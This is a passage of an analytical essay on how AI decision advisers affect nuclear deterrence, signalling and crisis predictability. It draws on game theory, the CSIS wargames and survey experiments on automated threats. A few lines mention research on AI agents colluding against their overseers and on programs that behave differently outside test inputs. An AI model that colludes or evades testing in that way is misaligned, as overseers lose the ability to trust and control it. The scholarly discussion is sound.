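The rival in the model can only act or hold back, whereas most real challengers choose how much to take. In Fearon's bargaining model, taking more raises the risk of fighting, and a state that doesn't know how much harm its opponent expects from a war must weigh the two. Under very broad conditions, its best choice carries some risk of war. A rival could therefore end up in a war through uncertainty alone, without optimism or faulty signals. The finding that only the average matters holds for a fixed prize, so it doesn't apply to a rival that can take a slice of territory and wait to see what happens.

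The model also represents the rival as guessing about the adviser but not adapting to it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) constructs two games in which a competent AI that shares the defender's aims leaves the defender worse off because the attacker knows about the AI.

In one game, the AI advises the defender privately. The defender can guess which of two situations it is in or decline to guess, and it loses 10 if it guesses wrong. Without the AI, it declines and gets 3. With the AI, it always guesses correctly, so the attacker switches to the move that works best against a well-informed opponent, and the defender gets only 2. The equivalent in a crisis would be a rival preparing a different kind of challenge because it expects the state to be well advised.

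In the other game, an AI's silence hurts the defender. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker that cannot tell which launches a minor attack, leaving the defender with a payoff of 2. Now suppose an AI can publicly prove that the defender is strong. When the defender is strong, the AI reveals this, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. When the AI reveals nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The −10 is extreme, but the AI would lower the average whenever the weak defender's payoff was below 1. Mattsson and colleagues point out that a binding promise of silence would solve the problem, but without one the AI will always reveal that a strong defender is strong.

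These are existence proofs, so they don't show how common such situations are. The second also requires an attacker that can choose between a small and a large attack, which the simple model does not allow.

The least realistic part of the calculation is the adviser's weight, which is fixed at 0.3 even though leaders' reliance on a system probably changes with experience and pressure. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle in which users first expect more of a technology than it can deliver and later trust it less than it deserves. If AI advisers follow that pattern, their weight could be greatest when their advice is worst. The article also says that awareness of the risks could instead make leaders more cautious about relying on algorithms, and that there is too little evidence to settle the matter. Horowitz and colleagues warn that opaque systems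 can lead users to surrender their judgement in a crisis, which would increase the weight just when the rival most needs to estimate it.

The weight also assumes that the leader's judgement and the adviser's are separate. A leader who reads a system's summary before forming a view has been influenced even if they then reject its recommendation, and one who chooses among options the system drafted may never see the one they would have preferred. The calculation also assumes that the observer sees the mobilisation, knows how often each kind of leader mobilises and updates its beliefs without error. A real rival may have to guess these figures and may hand the task to an AI system that misreads the signal.

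## Testing the claim that opaque advisers make a state harder to read

The rival in these calculations could put at least rough figures on the other state's adviser, but many critics of military AI doubt that a real rival could. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, warned that deterrence becomes "increasingly precarious" as states add "opaque and unpredictable AI systems" to their arsenals. Most people who study the subject seem to share this worry. The political scientist Michael Horowitz said in an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) that the idea of AI enhancing strategic stability was by far the minority view.

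The worry combines four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- A rival can no longer tell whether a move expresses a leader's intention or a system's output.
- A state's past behaviour is a poorer guide once someone has replaced or updated the model behind the advice.
- Leaders may be unable to explain their own moves, even when they want to.
- Faster decisions leave both sides less time to clear up a misunderstanding.

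Much of the published argument is about machines with authority to fire, so only some of it carries over to advisers.

### Intention or output

Theories of signalling treat a military move as something a person chose to do. Just Security adds that people tend to see intention where there is none, so a rival would probably read a purpose into a system's output. James Johnson argues in the Modern War Institute's *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems may send the enemy signals that commanders never intended. He also expects confusion when outsiders don't know how a decision mixes human and machine judgement.

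With an adviser, this could happen without any dramatic decision. Suppose the system recommends moving two destroyers as a routine precaution, and the president approves it along with a dozen other items. The rival sees the destroyers move and concludes that the president is ready to fight. If the rival knows about the adviser, it has to treat the move as weaker evidence of resolve, as in the earlier example, where mobilisation left an observer 71% confident of a leader's resolve instead of 80%.

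One objection to this claim is that leaders can overrule advice, so whatever they approve is what they intend. Horowitz makes a version of this point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He thinks many predictions of AI-driven escalation ignore how much leaders dislike limiting their own options and how much militaries want full control of their most destructive weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions on nuclear use.

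But a leader who can overrule a system may seldom do so. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. People without the aid did better than those with it, who missed events that it failed to flag and followed its recommendations even when their training and other, fully valid indicators contradicted them. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Johnson's view that AI tools will influence every stage of decision-making whether or not a person is in the loop.

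Other experiments suggest less deference. Christopher Whyte ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, comparing a crisis without AI, one with AI as a support tool and one in which AI had authority to decide. According to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, participants hesitated when the AI was in charge, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When the AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in traditional crisis decision-making. If real leaders respond the same way, a rival could still use what it already knew about them.

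The monitoring task was simpler than a crisis, and Whyte's participants may have been wary because the system was unfamiliar. Horowitz reports that in his research with Lauren Kahn, people with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most prone to overconfidence in it. An adviser's influence could therefore depend on who is in office, and a rival would need to know how familiar each leader was with such tools.

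Another objection is that governments were never transparent. Just Security concedes that reading an adversary's resolve "was never foolproof." Rivals have always had to distinguish what a leader wanted from what an organisation did.

I think this objection reduces the claim to one of degree. A foreign intelligence service can study a human adviser's speeches and career, and may recruit one of the adviser's colleagues. Its analysts also have a lifetime's experience of how people behave under pressure, and much less of how a model behaves, though the service may be able to buy access to the same model. Nobody seems to have measured how much less accurately observers judge a leader's resolve when they know software contributed to a decision.

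### Reactions to an AI accident

There is better evidence that rivals care whether a machine was involved. *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which US national security experts considered hypothetical crises. In one comparison, an accident involving a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon was AI-enabled than if only human operators were involved.

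This result may be surprising, because a malfunction is weaker evidence of a government's hostility than a decision is. Just Security explains it as a wish to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine." On that account, the experts traced the accident to the government's earlier choice to hand over the decision, and blamed it for that choice.

Kunertova (2026) concludes instead, in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, that escalation will depend on effects on the ground rather than on whether a system is AI-enabled. Her study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, included a workshop whose participants ranked responses to an imagined AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and regarded a nuclear electromagnetic pulse as politically unacceptable. The ranking shows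 which responses they thought escalatory, but Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's direct comparison of AI with human operators is a better test of whether AI itself makes a difference.

The result may not carry over to advisers. The accident involved a weapon, but with an adviser, a human has approved the move. Experts might blame that human as they would after any other mistake, or they might be angrier that the human followed a machine. The respondents were also all Americans judging an attack on American troops, and they were answering a survey rather than advising a president who would have to live with the consequences. At most, the finding suggests that a government should not count on the excuse "the system got it wrong" to calm a rival.

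Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also varied whether AI or humans analysed the intelligence on the experts' own side. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had done the analysis. They may have trusted the AI less, which would fit Whyte's finding that people grow cautious around unfamiliar systems. If so, a state could be slower to respond after adopting an AI adviser, even an aggressive one, and a rival that tested only the model would miss this.

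### Past behaviour after a change of model

States learn about each other partly from past encounters. Robbin Laird, a defence analyst, argues in *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management* (2026) that crisis management relied on stable baselines and observable indicators, and that AI is eroding both. His argument concerns AI and international competition in general, and he offers no data. The narrower claim that a new model makes an adviser's record obsolete seems plausible after the Pentagon changed suppliers this year.

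A change of model matters more when the adviser has a greater weight. Suppose a state has punished 80% of past challenges and its adviser has had a weight of 0.3 throughout. Even if the old model always recommended punishment and the new one never does, the chance of punishment falls only to 50%. A smaller change, from a model that recommends punishment 90% of the time to one that does so 50% of the time, lowers the chance to 68%. Both figures are above the 43% that was enough to deter the rival in the earlier example. At a weight of 0.8, the smaller change would lower the chance to 48%, only five percentage points above that level.

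If leaders keep most of the decision for themselves, a rival should worry more about an election than a software update, because a new president can change the 70% of the decision that leaders control. But everyone knows when a new president takes office, whereas a rival could miss a model update and would then keep relying on the old record with too much confidence.

The weight a state gives its adviser could change too, even if the model stayed the same. Accidents can deepen the distrust that Horowitz expects to follow early enthusiasm. He cites a survey from almost a decade ago suggesting that soldiers calling for air support preferred aircraft with a pilot aboard to drones with identical capabilities. A state that had followed its adviser closely in one crisis might ignore it in the next because of an embarrassing error in between, and its rival would probably not know about the error.

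Some people argue the opposite, that a machine could make a state's behaviour more regular. The classic case is Schelling's "little black box", an imagined device that retaliates automatically. An article in War on the Rocks quotes the reasoning that the "more automatic it is, the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions".

Little of this applies to an AI adviser, which a leader can overrule, but an adviser might still make a leader somewhat more predictable. Johnson lists human weaknesses that decision-support tools might correct, including groupthink, skewed judgements of risk and a reluctance to abandon sunk costs. Deterrence theory mostly assumes that leaders weigh what they stand to lose and gain, so an adviser that pushed a leader to do this would make the leader behave more as a rival expects.

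Johnson also thinks AI might use force where a human commander would not. The model would determine which effect is larger, and I don't know of any study that compares how consistently the same leaders act across crises with and without an adviser. Even a perfectly consistent adviser would help a rival only if the rival had seen enough of its decisions to recognise the pattern, and states rarely have enough crises with each other for that.

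### Explaining one's own move

A rival can ask a government to explain an alarming move, but Just Security warns that the government may not have a good answer. It borrows the term "predatory abstract systems" from Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, for dense sets of rules and procedures that outsiders, and probably insiders, cannot decipher. Mazarr's examples include automated phone trees and online chatbots. Just Security also expects responsibility to blur as operators, designers and regulators merge into a collective agent called "AI", which, like "the market", is hard to hold to account. And it doubts that officials in a crisis have the time or inclination to check how the model was trained.

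A leader who followed an adviser can still honestly explain that the system estimated an attack was likely and that their response seemed a reasonable precaution. That may not be enough, because the rival wants to know which of its actions made an attack look likely, so that it can stop them. If the leader can't identify those actions, the assurance that "if you stop I won't" loses much of its use, since neither side knows what the rival has to stop.

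The objection that governments were never transparent is strongest here. Leaders have always given partial or self-serving explanations, and some probably didn't know why they had acted. A human analyst's intuition can be as hard to explain as a model's output. But a president can ask the analyst which photograph mattered to an estimate and hold the analyst to the answer. A language model will also answer that question, but it is hard to know whether its answer describes what actually produced the estimate.

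The closest thing to a real case is the strike on the school in Minab, where people close to the American systems still disagreed months later about AI's part in it. The strike was a targeting decision in a war already under way, and the dispute was partly about blame, which gave people reasons to be evasive. Still, it shows that a government can struggle to establish afterwards what its software contributed, and it would have to know that before it could explain the software's role to a rival.

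### Less time to clarify

In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua argues that AI speeds up warning more than it speeds up understanding. He starts with China's military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. Sensors picked up the ships and aircraft quickly, but it took much longer to decide whether Beijing was making a political point, trying to coerce Taiwan or preparing for war. AI played no special part in that crisis, which Phua uses only to show the conditions new warning systems will face.

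He argues that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion, so an early warning may prompt them to raise readiness, send more surveillance aircraft or consult allies. The rival sees some of this and may mistake surveillance for targeting, or consultation for coalition-building. It then takes precautions of its own. Soon each government is responding partly to reactions it provoked, even though every step may have been prudent at the time.

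Of the four claims, this one requires the fewest assumptions about the AI, because the problem arises even if the system is accurate and humans make every decision. Phua points out that rules about reliability and human oversight would not remove it. He suggests that before acting on a warning, leaders ask whether the response is visible to others, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to unwind, and whether it closes off options too early. A private alert to one's own staff passes all four tests more easily than a naval deployment does.

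Speed can also help, as both Phua and Horowitz acknowledge. If a system detects a launch sooner and the missile takes just as long to arrive, the leader has more time to think. Horowitz suggests that this could reduce the pressure to strike first in response to a false warning. Whether it does depends on whether leaders use the extra minutes to check the warning or to get their own forces moving sooner.

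The historical cases show that time for checking matters, but they involve older technology. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. In 1995 Russian leaders had to decide whether a rocket fired from Norway was a threat, and did not launch a strike. In both cases a person doubted or examined a warning before acting. An officer today might be less inclined to doubt a system with a better record.

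Evidence from simulations is mixed. Johnson cites RAND wargames in which the risk of escalation was generally lower when humans made most of the decisions, partly because this allowed more time to find a way out. Whyte's participants, however, slowed down when the AI was in charge. Johnson calls the RAND findings tentative and describes the whole debate about AI and deterrence as "largely a theoretical and speculative endeavor." His longer 2020 article, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, concludes that more automation and less human decision-making together will probably raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. This conclusion does not cover a state whose leaders use AI only for advice.

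### The 2023 CSIS wargames

The most direct experiment on uncertainty about a rival's AI is a pair of tabletop exercises that the CSIS Futures Lab ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played officials of Green State, which has a treaty with a small country called Orange State. Orange has a maritime dispute with Purple State, and Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. CSIS used invented countries so that players would be less likely to bring in their views of China or the United States.

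CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, which met in separate rooms with a facilitator. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives, and only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. One group knew how Purple's capabilities compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how far it had built AI into its decisions.

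Purple's moves followed a script that the players didn't know about:

1. In the opening crisis, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options, graded by how escalatory they were.
2. Purple then fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Twenty got through, and four of Green's military advisers died. Players chose a military response and said which part of Purple's military network it should affect, such as its sensors, communications or weapons.
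3. Purple launched large conventional strikes on Orange and Green, hitting some of Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players chose another military response.

In the second and third rounds, players also rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation, on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large-scale nuclear attack on civilian targets).

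On most measures the two groups did not differ significantly. Both combined different instruments of power in the opening crisis, and their responses were similarly severe on average. They also did not differ significantly in which part of Purple's network they chose to attack or in how they rated nuclear risk in either round. CSIS takes this as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory.

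Some differences did appear. In the first round, players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest signals 10 times, compared with 4 times in the other group. They thought Purple's systems would pick up weak signals, which would let them stay defensive while looking for a way out. Players who didn't know about Purple's AI preferred to probe with signals at the third of the six levels, which made up 60% of their choices (23), compared with 36% (14) in the group that knew.

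By the third round, the difference between the two groups' conventional responses was statistically significant. The players who knew about Purple's AI ordered limited strikes, and some said they were signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders. Those who didn't know chose a stronger response that was still below the nuclear threshold. They called this "escalating to de-escalate", and CSIS interprets it as an attempt to make up for what they didn't know.

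| Measure | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of instruments, round 1 | Several combined | Several combined | No |
| Average severity, round 1 | Similar | Similar | No |
| Mildest signals, round 1 | 10 | 4 | CSIS reports counts only |
| Third-level signals, round 1 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | CSIS reports counts only |
| Part of the network attacked | Leaned towards decision-making | Leaned towards weapons | No |
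| Perceived nuclear risk, rounds 2 and 3 | Similar | Similar | No |
| Conventional response, round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes | Yes |

With only about 14 players in each group, the findings of no difference are weak evidence that none exists. A study this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is slightly larger than one standard deviation, which is a very large effect. The study could easily have missed a moderate increase in perceived nuclear risk.

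The first-round differences are suggestive at best. The percentages imply about 38 choices in each group. If the choices were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in third-level signals roughly 4 to 7% of the time, depending on the test, and a gap as large as the one in the mildest signals 8 to 14% of the time. The true probabilities are higher because each player made three choices, so the choices were not independent, and because CSIS picked out these two levels from a scale of six.

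The third-round result has a similar problem. CSIS compared the groups on at least six measures. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant at the 5% level about a quarter of the time. The players also discussed the crisis with others in the same room, so one persuasive person could have moved several votes. The result does fit the players' stated reasons and is in the same direction as the first-round probing, which makes a fluke somewhat less likely.

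The scripted opponent also limits the findings because Purple escalated whatever the players did. The games therefore could not show whether uncertainty about AI led players to predict Purple wrongly, or whether a better-informed Green would have deterred it. CSIS acknowledges that no group faced a rival without AI. It also describes the known capabilities as balanced, so the group that knew them also had the reassurance that the two sides were evenly matched. The stronger strikes in the other group might reflect fear that Purple was ahead. CSIS would like to repeat the games with more players, including more from outside the United States.

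If the third-round result is real, opacity has a drawback for the state that maintains it. Green responded to Purple's hidden AI with harder conventional strikes, not with the greater caution that Johnson suggests uncertainty might produce. This is in tension with Kunertova's recommendation that NATO should "deter by ambiguity" by keeping its sensitive AI assets unexplainable to adversaries. Her main concern is protecting those assets from attack, though, and a state could hide how its systems work while being open about who makes the decisions.

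### Which claims have evidence

The claim about intention and output has the most support, though the support is indirect. Experts judge a rival's error more harshly when a machine was involved, and players in CSIS's game acted more forcefully when they didn't know what Purple's AI was doing. Neither study tested whether people misread a leader's resolve. The claim about time has a plausible mechanism and some historical support, but simulations give conflicting results. The claim that a state has difficulty explaining its own moves rests on the argument about opacity and one disputed strike. I found no direct evidence that replacing a model makes a state's record less useful, and the arithmetic suggests the effect is small unless leaders defer heavily to the model.

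A better experiment would measure how accurately people predict a state's behaviour. Researchers could give two groups the same record of a state's behaviour in past crises, tell one group that the state's leaders had used an AI adviser, and ask both to forecast its next move. They could also tell some participants that the state had since replaced the model. If the group that knew about the adviser forecast no worse than the other, the claim that advisers make a state harder to read would lose much of its support.

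## Testing the claim that documented AI policies make a state easier to predict

If an AI adviser makes a state harder to read, the state could compensate by publishing its rules for using one. A rival might then predict the state's behavior better than when it had to guess at a leader's temper. Game theory supports this idea for players who can read each other's decision rules and be sure that each side will follow them. States don't fully meet either condition, and the closest experiment concerns automated launch, not advice.

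### The case for a written policy

A government can put an AI model through the same crisis a hundred times to see how often it recommends punishment, which a rival can't do with a president. Suppose the government published a report showing that a particular version of its adviser recommended punishment in 85 of 100 runs when the rival seized an island, and in 3 of 100 when the rival only held an exercise nearby. If the rival in the earlier example believed the report, it could narrow its estimate of the overall chance of punishment from between 0.38 and 0.62 to about 0.6, well above the 0.43 needed to deter it.

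If a state publishes a written policy in peacetime, a rival's staff also has time to study it, ask about it through diplomats and compare it with what the state does in smaller incidents. Khrushchev lacked that time when Kennedy's speech contradicted McNamara's published strategy.

Publishing an AI policy can also tie a leader's hands. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, cite survey experiments by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf in which Americans punished leaders for failing to carry out an explicit nuclear threat but not an ambiguous one. A leader who ignored a precise published policy would probably face similar punishment.

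The argument is weakest on consistency, because even a consistent system's output depends on the data people give it. The Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, that assessed the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz report that officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. This contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. An American analyst with all the program's rules would still have needed the data to foresee that reaction.

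The policies that nuclear states have published contain far less information than a test report would. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, collects them in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). They include the American promise to keep a human "in the loop", the joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, Britain's promise to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons, and France's endorsement of a promise of human control over all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

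Lin welcomes these statements but imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. This chain would technically comply, even though the leader would have no other information to go on. It is also unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early warnings or recommending targets, two stages where an AI adviser would be used. A rival can learn from these statements who will make the decision, but very little about what that person will decide.

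### Programs that can read each other

Game theorists have worked out what fully readable policies could achieve. Suppose two states are each deciding whether to mobilise, with payoffs chosen for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 2, and if both mobilise, each gets 1. If only one mobilises, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by mobilising whatever the other does, so both mobilise and get 1, although both would prefer that they both hold back and get 2.

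In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changes the game so that each player submits a computer program that chooses for them and can read the text of the other program. In this example, his solution would be a program that holds back if the other program is identical and otherwise mobilises. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits something else, the other's program mobilises and the first player gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

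The rule combines a threat with the kind of assurance that Schelling thought threats needed, and neither can be a bluff because the other side can read the rule. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea that players may gain by making their strategies depend on their opponents' actions back to Schelling's work in 1956. The program is also older than Tennenholtz's paper, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds it in work by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998).

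Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that players can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least its floor. A player's floor is the lowest payoff that the others can hold it to, which is 1 in this example. The programs play the agreed outcome when all the texts match, and punish any player whose text differs. Players who meet repeatedly can sustain similar outcomes through fear of later retaliation, but here the players need to meet only once.

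Some of the outcomes that readable rules can sustain are lopsided. One state could always hold back while the other mobilised half the time, for average payoffs of 1 and 2.5. Mutual mobilisation also remains an equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any equilibrium of the original game in which each player picks one action survives, because players can submit programs that ignore each other. Readable rules therefore make restraint possible but don't guarantee that it will happen or be fair.

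### Where states differ from programs

Tennenholtz's players write their programs in an agreed language. A government would more likely publish its policy in ordinary prose, which a rival can read but which doesn't determine what the state will do. The government could in principle publish the model instead, but a rival would struggle to interpret it. Lin explains that an advanced model stores everything it has learned in a vast set of numbers, which people generally cannot turn into rules they understand. Formal methods don't solve this because, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes, it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about the output of a large neural network.

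Tennenholtz's rule also requires an exact match. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program ends cooperation, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. Researchers have since designed programs that don't need an exact match, including one that cooperates only if it can find a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues, following earlier work by Critch and others, explain that two copies of this program will cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. Governments won't run identical advisers, so they would need something like this program, but it relies on a kind of proof that is very difficult to produce for large neural networks.

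Players in these games also act on whatever their programs choose, whereas a leader can read an adviser's recommendation and do the opposite.

Duclaux and colleagues study games in which players can see only part of each other's programs. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. They prove that if both players can do this, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game (leaving aside players who choose at random). Both states in the example would mobilise again, as if neither had published anything.

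Published policies are open to this problem because many different models and leaders could comply with the same text. Test results narrow the possibilities only for the situations tested. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program can behave differently on every input outside the test set, so testing deters misbehaviour only if real inputs look just like test inputs. A rival would also need a way to check that the state had tested the model it actually uses.

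Partial knowledge still has some value. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency let programs sustain more cooperation. They saw this as a danger because AI agents might collude against the people who oversee them, but two nuclear rivals would welcome more cooperation. The model also leaves out that states deal with each other repeatedly and that leaders may suffer at home for breaking their word. A policy should therefore help a rival most when the rival, or somebody with power over the leader, would notice a departure from it.

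### Dead Hand

No state is known to have come closer than the Soviet Union to letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Its Dead Hand system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, the system was designed to presume the leaders dead and pass launch authority to a bunker. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers there were to launch small command rockets that would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles. Some reports suggest that the system still exists.

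Dead Hand was only partly automated, since officers had to act at the end. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls it fundamentally defensive because it was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leaders. Its rule could be described in a few sentences, but it could deter only a rival that knew about it, as the president's adviser tells the Soviet ambassador about a doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

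### An automated threat over Estonia

An aggressor could use the same kind of system to deter others from helping its victim. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026) tested whether automation would make such a threat more convincing. Its scenario is set in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

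Participants read one of two versions of the threat:

- In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order to the Russian military.
- In the automated version, Putin announced that Russian AI systems would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. A computer would make the final decision. The agencies confirmed the order and also that Russia had switched the system on.

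Schwartz and Horowitz asked participants how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, how likely it was to use one by mistake even if NATO did not, and whether Britain should join in crossing the line.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public, about 400 for each version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 more people. Its text left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The third, in October 2024, used this milder wording with 117 UK MPs. Because there were so few, each MP read both versions, in random order.

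| Question | First public study (800) | Second public study (about 1,060) | MPs (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Russia carry out the threat? | 12.3 points more likely if automated | More likely if automated | 38.5% not automated, 39.1% automated; no significant difference |
| Should Britain defy it? | Less support if automated; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Less support if automated, but not a significant difference | About 9 points less support if automated |
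| Would Russia use a weapon by mistake? | More than 13 points more likely if automated | More likely if automated | 26.3% not automated, 28.2% automated; no significant difference |

The credibility results for the public are fairly solid, since the effect survived the milder wording. The result for MPs is more puzzling, because they thought the two threats equally likely to be carried out but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that the MPs may have thought voters would more readily forgive a retreat from something unprecedented.

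Neither explanation supports the claim that automation makes a state easier to predict. If the first is right, the automated threat worked because MPs found Russia harder to predict and reacted like the rival in the earlier example, which plans for the worst when it doesn't know the odds. If the second is right, the threat worked because it gave them an excuse.

The 9-point gap also amounts to a net change of only ten or eleven MPs. The MPs could see exactly how the two versions differed, so some may have guessed that automation was supposed to matter, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this seldom distorts results. All the participants were British and were responding to Russia, which has a record of nuclear threats and a semi-automated launch system in its past. That history may have made the threats more effective, while Estonia's membership of NATO would have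 made them less effective by giving the MPs a reason to defy Russia.

### What carries over to advice

The study is about automated launch, announced by the leader and confirmed by intelligence agencies. In theory, the irrationality of using nuclear weapons won't stop a computer from using them unless somebody programs it to. A leader with an AI adviser still cares about that irrationality, and a rival knows it. If the 12-point effect shrank in proportion to the adviser's weight, it would be less than four points at the weight of 0.3 from the earlier example, and might well be too small to detect with 400 people in each group.

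A finding about explicit threats probably carries over better. In Schwartz and Horowitz's first study, participants read a vaguer version of Putin's threat before either of the others. It warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft and added only that Russia's early-warning systems could detect them. After reading it, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line was 54% after the vague threat and 45% after the explicit one. MPs put the chance that Russia would use a weapon at 34.3% on average after the vague threat and about 39% after either explicit one. Among MPs, stating the consequence explicitly therefore increased the threat's credibility more than automating it did.

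This is the study's best evidence for publishing a policy, because a state can spell out consequences without any automation. But the explicit versions also included confirmation by intelligence agencies, which the vague one lacked, and participants always read the vague version first. Either may explain some of the difference, and a state can't supply the confirmation for itself.

The study also did not measure how accurate the estimates were. There was no real Russian decision to compare them with, so nobody can tell whether people who read about the automated system understood Russia better or were just more frightened of it.

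### Acting just below the line

Publishing a threshold shows a rival how much it can take without provoking a strike. Suppose the rival can take any share of the island, and the state will strike only if the rival takes more than half. If the state publishes this rule, the rival takes slightly less than half and avoids a strike.

Now suppose the state keeps the line secret, and the rival thinks it could be anywhere. If the rival takes a tenth of the island, it expects a 10% chance of being struck and losing 1.5, and a 90% chance of gaining 0.1. It would lose 0.06 on average, and more if it took a larger share, so it takes nothing.

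Secrecy works less well against a rival with less to lose. If the rival would lose only 0.5 from a strike, its best choice is to take a quarter of the island and accept what it sees as a one-in-four chance of being struck. If the real line was at half, the state would lose less territory than if it had published the line. But if the real line was at a fifth, taking a quarter would lead to a conflict that publication could have prevented.

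The Estonia study has a little evidence on this. Schwartz and Horowitz also asked whether respondents would support other military action to help Estonia, which Putin's threat did not explicitly cover but was meant to discourage. Explicit threats reduced support even for that. A frightening enough consequence may therefore also discourage actions that stop short of the line. However, the vague threat also named missiles and strike aircraft, so all respondents knew where the line was, and the study could not show whether hiding it would have deterred more.

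An AI adviser could also reveal a threshold the government meant to keep secret. If the system uses a commercial model, a rival can test its own copy on gradually more serious provocations and see where the recommendations change. It might find that the model seldom recommends a strike over one seized outpost but usually does over two. The state's own instructions and data could move that threshold, but the rival would still have a better idea of where to stop than it would from studying a leader who had never faced the question.

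Governments already use ambiguity deliberately, as the United States does about whether it would defend Taiwan. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the mainstream Chinese view is that Russia's largely ambiguous nuclear signals have deterred Western escalation without explicit threats. Ambiguity also makes it easier for a leader to back down, as the American survey experiments suggest. Even a state with an automated launch system might gain from leaving some doubt about whether it was on. Schwartz and Horowitz say this doubt could preserve part of the threat while reducing the damage to the state's reputation and the risk of escalation.

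A state that wants these benefits can't also have a policy that lets its rival predict everything it will do. A detailed policy suits a state that worries more about its rival blundering into war than about it taking small pieces of territory, and a vaguer one is better if the reverse is true.

### Changing the policy or ignoring it

A policy can become outdated even if nobody rewrites it. If the state replaces the model behind its adviser, the text may still be accurate about who decides and who checks, even though the advice has changed. Tennenholtz's program makes the opposite error, because it treats a harmless edit as a betrayal. A rival reading a policy in ordinary prose would have to avoid both errors. If it treated every new version as a new adviser, it would discard useful evidence several times a year, and if it ignored updates, it could miss the one that mattered. Version numbers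 and dated test results would help, but only if the state announced each change.

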